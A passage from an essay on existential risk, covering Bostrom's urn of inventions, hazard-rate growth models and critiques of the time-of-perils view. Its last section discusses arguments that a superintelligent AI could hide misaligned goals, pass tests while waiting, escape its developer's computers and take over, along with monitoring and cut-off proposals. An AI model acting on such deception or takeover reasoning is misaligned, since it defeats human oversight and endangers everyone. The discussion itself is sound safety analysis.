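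Thomas also compares Earth with a coin-tossing experiment. Jacob tosses a coin many times to estimate its chance of landing heads, and his dog sometimes barks when it sees heads. This time the dog never barks. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Similarly, once we have counted the eruptions, we can't improve our estimate of how often they happen by noting that none was fatal.

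Critics could object that a barking dog doesn't change how many people exist, while a fatal eruption does. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about chance shouldn't depend on how many people the outcome would create, though he expects this step to be controversial. He also imagines a Martian who has the same geological record of Earth as humans do and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian should trust the record, and Thomas sees no reason for a human with the same evidence to conclude otherwise. His argument seems convincing as mathematics, but it helps only with old dangers such as eruptions and asteroids.

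### Why the record says little about extinction

The record is weak evidence about extinction mainly because it contains so few relevant cases. Suppose people had already faced 20 dangers of their own making, each of which could have killed everyone, and had escaped them all. If each had carried a 14% chance of extinction, they would still have had about a 5% chance of escaping all 20. Even that record would therefore not firmly rule out a 14% risk from the next danger. The real record is much shorter, and it is doubtful whether even nuclear war belongs in it.

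Most of the successes also involved repeated attempts. Governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol several times because the first version was too weak. Borlaug spent years crossing varieties of wheat, most of which were no use. Engineers who missed a Y2K fault could still repair it in January 2000. These cases show that people are often good at solving problems when early failures are survivable, but they give much less reason to expect success at the first attempt.

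The conclusion also depends on which cases are chosen. Someone who lists famine, Y2K and ozone will conclude that people cope, but a list of cod, climate change and Covid-19 leads to the opposite conclusion. All six are famous, and people tend to forget warnings that weren't spectacularly right or wrong.

### What a fair sample would look like

A commenter on Schubert's post suggests testing for sleepwalk bias by gathering a representative sample of past predictions and warnings, but admits that this would be hard. Researchers would have to choose their sources before looking at outcomes. They might take every warning of a large disaster, including forgotten ones, from the reports of several national science academies between 1950 and 2000. For each warning, they would record what was predicted, by when, and whether the prediction assumed that nobody would act. They would also need a fixed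 definition of disaster, so that nobody could reclassify climate change to suit an argument.

Researchers studying past warnings would have to separate the disasters that people prevented from those that were never coming. Suppose a sample contained 100 warnings and 20 of the disasters happened. If specialists judged that 30 of the other 80 dangers had never been real, people would have prevented 50 of 70 real disasters, or about 71%. Counting those 30 as successes would raise the figure to 80%. The specialists should ideally make these judgements without knowing what happened, though that is nearly impossible with anything as well known as the ozone hole.

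Nobody seems to have published a sample like this. *Slow Threats and Environmental Policy* (Olson and Rejeski, 2018) mentions what may be the closest attempt, a retrospective analysis by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner for the European Environment Agency. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 environmental and health warnings that critics had called false alarms. They found only four cases in which regulators had clearly acted against a danger that wasn't real. In most of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question.

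Hansen and Tickner's result is good evidence against assuming that a warning was false because somebody later mocked it. But they began with disputed warnings and studied whether regulators had overreacted, not how often people act in time, so an estimator can't use their result to judge how likely a strong response to a new danger is.

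## Whether more knowledge and wealth lower the risk

People's past success in dealing with dangers is a weaker guide to the future if inventions keep increasing the harm that one mistake or attack can do. Anyone who relies on later correction has to assume that our ability to protect ourselves will grow at least as fast as our ability to cause destruction. Deutsch expects new knowledge to make people safer on balance, while Bostrom doubts that we can count on this.

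### An urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks we have avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy. We also can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent a technology.

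Bostrom's main example is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his example, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly have kept this secret. To persuade his colleagues not to publish, he would have had to explain the danger, which would have spread the knowledge. If the government had banned nuclear physics, physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot.

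According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
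- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so the hypothesis could be true even if no invention ever caused an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a separate version for existential catastrophes. He considers the main hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

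A vulnerable period can also end. In the example, it ends if people find an affordable way to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. Deutsch would expect them to find one if the laws of nature allow it, but his principle doesn't guarantee that the laws of nature allow a defence against every weapon.

### Surveillance and its dangers

Bostrom thinks that a general ability to cope with easily made weapons of mass destruction would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, which in some cases would have to be in place before anyone invents the weapon. The policing would have to be almost perfect. Suppose each of the 80 or so dangerous people implied by Deutsch's guess made one attempt. If the police had an independent 99% chance of stopping each attempt, they would have only a 45% chance of stopping all 80. At 99.9%, that rises to 92%.

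Bostrom also lists narrower measures that would protect against some black balls. Governments could run background checks on staff in certain laboratories and license amateur biologists. A few closely monitored companies could supply DNA to order, so nobody else would need a machine to make it. Surveillance of individuals would do little about a weapon that gives a large advantage to whichever country strikes first, so he wants better ways of settling international disputes to address that threat.

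*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written in reply, argues that surveillance on this scale would do more harm than good even if we cared only about existential risk. A state that can watch everyone doesn't have to prevent pandemics to stay in power, and it might even create them for that purpose. The essay adds that knowing the right policy doesn't make governments adopt it. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country keeps them because they benefit a small, politically active group.

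Bostrom's defenders point out that he also discusses the dangers of surveillance and never says surveillance would be right all things considered. They add that governments could watch only particular activities, and only for a limited time. That would be safer, but people would still need some way to make governments give up their powers afterwards.

The essay's other argument is that technology also protects people. Vaccines, masks and drugs can make a virus harmless without surveillance if they are cheap enough compared with the virus. The author concludes that developing new technologies faster gives people a better chance of finding the antidote in time.

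But people have to distribute a defence after inventing it. The defence may have to work everywhere and all the time, because an attacker may need to use a weapon only once. Suppose scientists develop a vaccine ten years before somebody creates the matching virus, and distributing the vaccine takes eight years. Everyone is then protected two years before the virus appears. If all inventions arrive twice as fast but distribution still takes eight years, the virus appears five years after the vaccine and people are exposed for three years. If the virus instead comes ten years before the vaccine, doubling the speed of invention cuts the period of exposure from 18 years to 13. Faster invention can therefore help or harm, depending on which technology comes first and how quickly people can put the defence to use.

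### Adding up the risk of each year

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argue that growth usually makes humanity safer in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build their argument on the hazard rate. Measured yearly, this is roughly the chance that an existential catastrophe happens in a given year if none has happened before. If the hazard rates of all future years add up to *X*, the chance of surviving them all is:

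e^(−X)

where e is about 2.718. With a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, *X* reaches 1 after 1,000 years, and the chance of surviving that long is 37%. After 10,000 years it is about 1 in 22,000. But if the rate halves every 50 years, *X* never exceeds about 0.07, and humanity has a 93% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. A long future is therefore possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite.

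In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that technology has to pass through three stages before the risk almost disappears:

| Stage | Yearly hazard rate | Total risk if each stage lasts 50 years | Total risk if each stage lasts 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present technology | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| More dangerous technology | 0.4% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
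| Safer technology | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| All three | | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The chance of getting through all three stages is 74% at the slower speed and 86% at the faster one. Speeding up brings the dangerous stage forward by 25 years, which may look reckless at the time, but it also shortens that stage. If people stayed at present technology forever, the yearly risk would remain 0.1%, and a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain.

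In this example, though, people who stopped would need 300 years to accumulate as much risk as those who went through all three stages at the slower speed. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* points out that stagnation might be better if the risk would have to rise very high before it fell. If the hazard rate in the dangerous stage were 4% instead of 0.4%, only 12% of civilisations that carried on would get through, while one that stopped would have more than a 12% chance of surviving the next 2,000 years. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries would then prefer to stop, but someone who cares about the next million years would prefer to go on.

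### Why richer societies buy more safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect safer technology to arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption society should give up for safety, by banning dangerous processes, for instance, or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate becomes:

δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here *A* is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum people could consume, and *x* is the share of that maximum they do consume. The constant *k* sets the overall level of danger, α measures how much technology raises the hazard rate, and β measures how much consuming less lowers it.

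If α is 1 and β is 2, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate when *x* stays the same. But people could instead keep their consumption the same and spend everything they gained on safety. That would halve *x*, so the hazard rate would be 2 × ¼, or half what it was before. People can lower the risk this way without consuming less whenever β is larger than α.

People also have more reason to invest in safety as they get richer, because an extra pound of consumption means less to them and they have a more comfortable life to lose. Works in Progress' *Securing Posterity*, Aschenbrenner's popular account of an earlier version of the paper, argues that they therefore spend more on it as the economy grows. Economists measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value with a number called γ (gamma), which Trammell and Aschenbrenner set to 1.5. A year of life is then worth 2 ×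 (1 − 1/√C), where *C* is consumption measured in multiples of the level at which life is barely worth living.

At a consumption level of 4, a year of life is worth 1, and losing a tenth of consumption reduces that value by about 5%. At 100, a year is worth 1.8, and losing a tenth reduces it by only 0.6%. The richer person also has less to gain from further growth, since a year can never be worth more than 2. She would accept at most a 10% chance of death in exchange for unlimited wealth, while the poorer person might accept 50%. *When Technology Goes Bad* describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which people can become so rich that they stop growth rather than risk losing everything for a small gain.

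The planner therefore accepts new dangers at first and pays to reduce them later, so the hazard rate rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists have used for pollution.

For humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely in this model, β must be larger than α and γ must be larger than 1. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is certain eventually. If γ is exactly 1, the rate falls in proportion to 1 divided by the time elapsed. Catastrophe is still certain eventually, because the years from 100 to 1,000 add as much risk as those from 1,000 to 10,000, and so on. When both conditions hold and the planner chooses well, speeding up growth always lowers the total risk in this version of the model.

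In one simulation, technology improves by 2% a year from 1949. The hazard rate reaches 0.1% today, peaks at a little under 0.2% around 2049, and then declines. The chance of survival from now on is about 65%. Most of the remaining danger comes after the peak because the hazard rate falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, halving about every 170 years.

In the model, a ten-year jump in technology today would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Safety policy has a much larger effect. If people always consumed 10% less than the planner chooses, and technology grew as before, the hazard rate would be 19% lower and the chance of survival would be just over 70%. The model therefore supports spending on safety more strongly than it supports speeding up growth.

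The simulation also assumes that governments will make large sacrifices for safety. In the long run, technology would let people increase their consumption by 2% a year, but the planner allows only 0.8%, so the share they consume would halve about every 58 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on specifically reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its income. They reasonably think this figure greatly understates safety effort, since it leaves out regulation and work on smaller disasters. They add that nobody was making any such effort 300 years ago. Safety effort has grown since then, but it is still far below the level in the simulation.

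### When growth raises the risk

Faster growth can be disastrous if safety doesn't improve along with it. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. The hazard rate after *t* years is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology stays at 1, the cumulative hazard over all time is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival falls to 14%. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Stagnation is safest in this example because growth raises the hazard rate without speeding up the safety measures.

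Rivalry can also keep wealth from improving safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early draft, one commenter argues that countries may spend money on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and getting richer doesn't necessarily reduce that fear. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar problem in a model of competing companies. If the market is large enough, the companies race to build AGI even though, on average, they would lose by achieving it, so they could all want more safety and still not get it.

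Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but think the failure would have to be "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from the best available. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model can't show whether it is bad enough to reverse the result, because that depends on how governments behave.

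The models described so far leave out the possibility that developing a new technology may itself be risky. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* calls this risk step hazard, and calls the risk of living with existing technology state hazard. Developing technology faster reduces the total state hazard because society spends less time at each stage, but society still has to go through the same risky steps.

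The effect of speed depends on whether hurrying makes each step more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people will make a fixed amount of progress, which would take 100 years at the present speed. Existing technology adds a hazard of 0.1% a year. Developing new technology adds 0.4% a year at the present speed, but this rises with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it.

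| Speed | Total risk from existing technology | Total risk from development | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the present speed | 0.40 | 0.10 | 61% |
| Half the present speed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Present speed | 0.10 | 0.40 | 61% |
| Twice the present speed | 0.05 | 0.80 | 43% |

In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". That rate could still be below the present one, as in the table, where the safest speed is half the present speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog that quotes the revised version, is therefore wrong to infer that slowing technological progress usually makes disaster more likely. To know whether we are going too fast, we would have to measure how much hurrying adds to the danger of each new technology, which is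 very hard.

Good policy can make faster development safer. With the values in the simulation, and once safety measures have begun, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk unless the hazard of development rises faster than the fifth power of its speed. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model makes it too easy to protect against several dangers at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases protects people from every laboratory in the area, however many there are, but each laboratory has to buy its own safety cabinets.

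### The time of perils

Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and Ord thought that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will become very low if we survive the next few centuries.

Whether existential risk falls over time matters a great deal for people who want to protect the distant future. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive five more centuries on average, and removing only this century's risk would raise that average to six. But suppose the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 per century after this one. Removing this century's risk would then add about 1,667 centuries on average, because humanity could expect a very long future if it survived this century.

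The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that existential risk will become extremely low. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he examines three arguments that it will and finds none of them convincing. One is that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that the risk will fall to that level once wisdom catches up. Thorstad says nobody has made this argument precise. He tries two ways of doing so, and neither gives a compelling reason to expect such a fall.

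Thorstad also rejects the argument from the Kuznets curve, as Aschenbrenner presented it in an early draft. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids his criticism. The model does offer a reason why risk could fall, since people become more willing to pay for safety as they grow richer. But it shows only that risk would fall if a sensible planner were in charge, and Thorstad can still ask why we should expect one.

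Another reply is that the hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. If there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall as in the example, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 1 in 6 per century, removing this century's risk still adds about 168 centuries on average. This gives people who care about the distant future a good reason to work on present dangers. But it doesn't show that humanity will probably survive, because there is still a 90% chance that the risk stays at 1 in 6, in which case humanity almost certainly dies out within a few thousand years.

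Critical rationalists might expect the risk to fall for Deutsch's reasons, without this arithmetic. But defences would still have to improve fast enough to keep the total risk, summed over all future years, finite. A society will not last if it solves every problem it faces but then meets a new 0.1% yearly risk each time.

### Putting protection first

People can try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, a policy known as differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results concern accelerating all technologies at once, but they agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down research in general.

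*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly argues for directing researchers towards goals other than accelerating science, and suggests that doing so for several years could be quite valuable. It quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that prohibiting technology was contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age. Paying scientists to work on vaccines is easier than forbidding them to work on viruses, and does less damage if the forecast is wrong.

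In the earlier example, the vaccine arrived ten years before the virus, which left two years to spare. If extra money brought the vaccine forward by another five years, people would have seven years to spare, even if nobody delayed the virus. The policy could fail if the same discovery helped people make both the vaccine and the virus. For example, learning why a virus spreads easily may help biologists design a better vaccine, but it may also help somebody design a more dangerous virus.

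Holding back a dangerous technology can also have unexpected effects. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of campaigners against nuclear power, who did not intend to support coal. People still wanted more electricity, so delaying nuclear power stations meant burning more coal. To judge whether a delay will reduce the risk, people therefore have to work out what others will use instead.

Choosing protective technologies in advance seems to require foresight that critical rationalists say nobody has. Chemists introduced CFCs as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, decades before anyone suspected that they could damage the ozone layer. A committee choosing protective technologies at the time might well have chosen CFCs.

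But the policy doesn't require anyone to predict what will be discovered. We already know that better air filters would protect people from many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet. Wildavsky's general resources work the same way, and so does wealth. *AI acceleration*, which favours faster growth, says that rich countries can deal with problems as they happen and so "don't need perfect foresight". That is true of many problems, but a rich country can still be too late if it starts work on a defence only after the danger appears.

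How much foresight a funder needs depends on how much harm her mistakes would do. If a wrong choice raises the risk as much as a right choice lowers it, she has to be right more than half the time, but if it does three times as much harm, she has to be right more than three-quarters of the time. She can probably manage that with air filters and disease monitoring, because we have good explanations of how they protect people and it is hard to see how anyone would use them as weapons. For a field of biology whose uses nobody yet understands, she may do no better than chance, in which case Popper's argument is a good reason not to try to steer it.

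Deutsch in effect recommends the same policy when he calls for more work on artificial pandemics and asteroid defences, because he is choosing which knowledge people should try to create first. His objection to prophecy is stronger against a century-long plan that classifies every future technology as safe or dangerous. A funder can avoid that mistake by setting priorities for a few years at a time and revising them when scientists learn something new.

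## Whether advanced AI allows more than one attempt

AI is the largest danger on Ord's list. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people can't learn to control it from their mistakes, because the mistake that matters would kill everyone. Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build a machine far cleverer than any person, but he soon became more worried about the dangers and turned the institute towards preventing them. Soares is its president.

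The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than every human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They were not worried about any system that existed when they wrote the book.

### Why the first attempt might have to succeed

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains how they reach this conclusion. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until an AI model performs well, rather than writing the rules it follows. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will behave in every situation. A model that learns to succeed at difficult tasks also tends to act as if it has goals, just as a chess program acts as if it wants to win.

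Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI's goals to differ from the ones its engineers intended. In the same way, evolution favoured people who survived and had children, yet people crave ice cream. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody able to switch you off. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to get rid of us, even without malice.

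Engineers usually fix a bad design after seeing it fail. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for advanced AI, because an AI weak enough to test safely is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test only on Earth before it has to survive near Mars. They also mention nuclear reactors, where a runaway reaction can happen too fast for the operators to stop it, and computer security, where an intelligent opponent searches for the one gap in the defences, as a superintelligence might.

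Good behaviour in a test is also less reassuring if the system can tell that misbehaving would gain it nothing. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, points out in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that an AI too weak to take over the world may not try, because the attempt wouldn't achieve its goals. The first system to scheme seriously could therefore be the first one able to take over.

Suppose engineers start with a 50% estimate that a model's goals are safe, and assume that a safe model would pass every test. If an unsafe model would have a 50% chance of failing each test, ten passes raise their estimate to 99.9%. If it would have only a 5% chance of failing each test, ten passes raise the estimate to just 63%. If an unsafe model would pass every test until it was strong enough to overpower humans, any number of passes before that point would leave the estimate at 50%.

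This is a good reason to distrust a clean test record, but it doesn't show that the model's goals are bad. Kraus notes that nobody supervised evolution, whereas engineers can stop a training run, examine the model and add new tests. He also thinks the analogies in Yudkowsky and Soares's book prove less than they seem to. They list ways superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, but one could reply that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants.

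### Whether gradual progress gives more chances

Clara Collier, a writer who also worries about superintelligent AI, reviewed the book in *More Was Possible* (2025). She thinks the single-attempt argument assumes, without saying so, that present systems are too unlike a superintelligence for studying them to teach us anything. She says that if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast, we will have "more than one shot at the goal". Engineers could practise on systems almost as capable as the dangerous one.

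She complains that the book explains in only two sentences of its introduction why AI might leap suddenly from below human ability to far above it. AI has spent years between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, though Yudkowsky once predicted that it would spend almost no time there. Kraus can't see why the authors expect a clean break either. He suggests that they may be thinking of how human intelligence pulled away from that of chimpanzees once our brains had grown several times larger, but nobody knows whether AI will do anything similar.

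Harms answers that slow progress would help, and he wants governments to slow AI down, but he denies that this would provide a second attempt. If astronomers found a killer asteroid too late to send more than one mission, engineers would have only one attempt, even though they already know a lot about spacecraft and all of it is relevant. He thinks current AI research is similarly relevant but insufficient. A failed takeover attempt by a weaker system would give people useful information, but it wouldn't give them experience with a system strong enough to succeed.

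*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try but thinks they can learn something about it from experiments and failures beforehand. His distinction seems right, and it settles part of the argument between Collier and Harms, since Collier is mostly counting the practice attempts and Harms is counting the critical one.

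A hypothetical example shows how much the practice could help. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a training method produces systems that would seize power if they could. A very capable system of this kind would succeed 90% of the time, so building one straight away carries a 27% risk of a takeover. Suppose instead that engineers first use the same method to build a weaker system, which would succeed only 10% of the time if it tried. If it tries and fails, people may find the flaw and fix it before they build the stronger one.

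| What a badly trained weaker system does | Total risk with a 50% chance of a fix | Total risk with a 90% chance of a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to seize power | 15% | 5% |
| Waits | 27% | 27% |

Gradual progress can therefore cut the risk by four-fifths, even though the final step still allows only one attempt. But this requires the weaker system to reveal the flaw. If it waits, people gain only what they find by examining it.

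In the comments on Harms's post, Clara Collier withdrew some of her wording about sudden leaps, but she doubts that any particular level of intelligence makes a system able to take over the world, because its success also depends on what everyone else does. She expects a wide range of AI systems that are better than human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and within that range people's choices would matter a great deal. The biologists she has spoken to doubt that even a very intelligent machine could design the weapons in the book's story without many slow experiments.

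Deutsch and Pinker gave Walker a similar reason for doubting that AI will suddenly outpace us. Pinker said that clinical trials take time however fast a computer thinks, and Deutsch said the same of the experiments a machine would need to improve its own hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, according to Kraus, that a superintelligence would learn far more from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. That could save a lot of time, but nobody knows how much. Theft or sabotage by computer would also need much less laboratory work than creating a new germ.

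If Collier is right about this range, there may be no sharp line between practice and the final attempt. This is encouraging, but some of the practice would be dangerous. In the example, the weaker system had a 10% chance of winning, and no one should take that risk just to learn something.

### Warnings that sound like forecasts

Yudkowsky and Soares often limit their claim to AI built with present techniques. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* is sympathetic to that version but objects that they slide between it and the unqualified claim in their book's title. The limited claim is a conditional forecast. To support the unqualified one, they also need to show that people won't find better techniques in time, which is a claim about how people will respond.

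Kraus thinks the book is weak on this. In its fictional story, an AI called Sable can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, but its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI laws. Sable starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus says the authors sometimes assume that society will sleepwalk into superintelligence, which is the mistake Schubert describes. In their online notes, they say that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". The cod collapse supports that claim, but the ozone treaty is evidence against it.

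Collier has the same complaint about certainty. She would have agreed with a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Soares try to show that nothing anyone plans to do could work, which is much harder, and she doesn't think they succeed.

William MacAskill also reviewed the book and found its arguments disappointing. In the comments on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, suggesting a range of 1% to 40%. He wants many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI down at the most dangerous stage. He worries that people who hear only about a worldwide ban will decide that it can't happen and give up. He once failed to persuade someone who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety, because that person thought "AI safety"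 meant stopping AI.

One critic replied that these smaller measures wouldn't keep us alive. He doubted that they would bring the risk below 50%, and he would be comfortable only at about 0.1%. Suppose the risk is 20% and each measure removes a fifth of what remains. Five measures would cut the risk by about two thirds, to 6.6%. Reaching 0.1% would take 24 measures, and they would all have to keep working against an AI trying to defeat them. So the measures can be worth taking, as MacAskill argues, and still leave far too much risk, as his critic argues.

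MacAskill and the critic also disagree about who has the burden of proof. MacAskill asks how anyone can be confident that all the safety work people might do, including work with the help of advanced AI, will be insufficient, and the critic asks how anyone can be confident that it will be sufficient. Both questions are fair, and neither side has a good answer. But someone can support a worldwide ban without being sure that safety work will fail, as long as they think failure is likely enough to justify what people would lose. Someone who wants to build a superintelligence soon needs to think failure is very unlikely.

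### Slow adoption and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will have decades to adapt. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to use them. Methods may improve suddenly, but the other two stages take much longer.

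"AI as Normal Technology" uses electric power as its historical example. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. The paper also reports that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

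"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will be adopted most slowly where mistakes are most harmful. The software company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because companies couldn't let them learn by crashing.

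Narayanan and Kapoor answer the single-attempt argument by arguing that an AI system has to do well at less important tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a shopkeeper asks a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, she will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They accept that some AI models have already behaved deceptively, but they consider this an engineering problem and point out that engineers can examine the inside of a system and use other AI to check it.

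Narayanan and Kapoor therefore care less about how clever AI becomes than about how much power people give it. Companies can restrict what a system has access to, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, much as Wildavsky did. Governments would build early warning systems, require companies to report accidents, and protect employees who reveal dangers. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few organisations, because everyone would then depend on those organisations not to fail. They admit that spreading it widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change their policies.

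*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and is weak evidence about the technology they are adopting. It uses chess as a warning. After losing to a computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed and expect the same to happen in few important tasks. Their critic replies that people's predictions of protein shapes had stalled at about 40% accuracy when an AI system reached about 90%, and that speed didn't explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The critic thinks both predictions have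 already failed or soon will. This matters for safety because, if people eventually add nothing to an AI system's decisions, a person who has to approve each one will be tempted to approve them all.

Slow adoption also protects people only from systems that can't do harm until they are adopted. An AI model could escape from its developer's computers before any hospital or bank had bought it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from the use of AI, not its development, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. So their case is convincing for AI in medicine or transport but much weaker for the system that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

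They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the risk is zero, as further observations did for asteroid 2024 YR4. Their critic thinks AI is more like nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from what people will do. AI risk seems to involve both kinds of uncertainty. Researchers might discover whether a given training method produces dangerous goals, but they can't find out by experiment whether every company will stop using it.

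### Whether safety research can come too early

Deutsch separates AI from AGI more sharply than most people do. In the talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), he held that progress in one is not progress in the other. He regards present AI as an ordinary technology that needs ordinary safety standards. He told Walker that how many deaths to accept from driverless cars is a political question, and that engineers can then work to the chosen limit. An AGI, in his view, would be a person, able to create new explanations. He compared an AGI safety researcher to a "starship safety researcher", who can't know what could go wrong because nobody knows how starships will work.

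The comparison would be fair if AGI had nothing in common with current AI systems. Since Deutsch made it in late 2023, AI systems have produced new mathematical proofs, including one that disproved a central conjecture in geometry, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Deutsch might still deny that this is creativity in his sense. But a system can be dangerous without being a person, just as a chess program can beat a human player without having a mind.

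Deutsch has a proposal for making AGI safe. He thinks a creative machine can't also be obedient, so forcing one to work for us would be slavery, and a slave revolt is the most plausible way for AGI to cause a disaster. He wants people instead to bring AGIs into society as members with rights, and to change the laws on education and much else so that AGIs don't become enemies of civilisation. The podcast *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* presents his view that AGIs will then be no more dangerous than humans. People would need to examine this proposal before the first AGI exists.

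Deutsch's comparison of AI to children also relies on a kind of correction that may not carry over to machines. Children spend nearly twenty years among adults who are stronger than they are and can correct them, whereas a machine might copy itself in minutes. If it had picked up bad values, every copy would have them too, so we can infer little about a million copies of the same mind from Deutsch's guess that only one child in 100 million becomes a serious danger.

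Pinker has a different reason for expecting AI to stay safe. He told Walker that an intelligent machine needn't want freedom or anything else people want, because its goals are separate from its intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that goals and intelligence are separate, but conclude that we should be terrified. Pinker assumes that designers will choose a sensible goal, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think present training methods don't let anyone choose an AI's goals.

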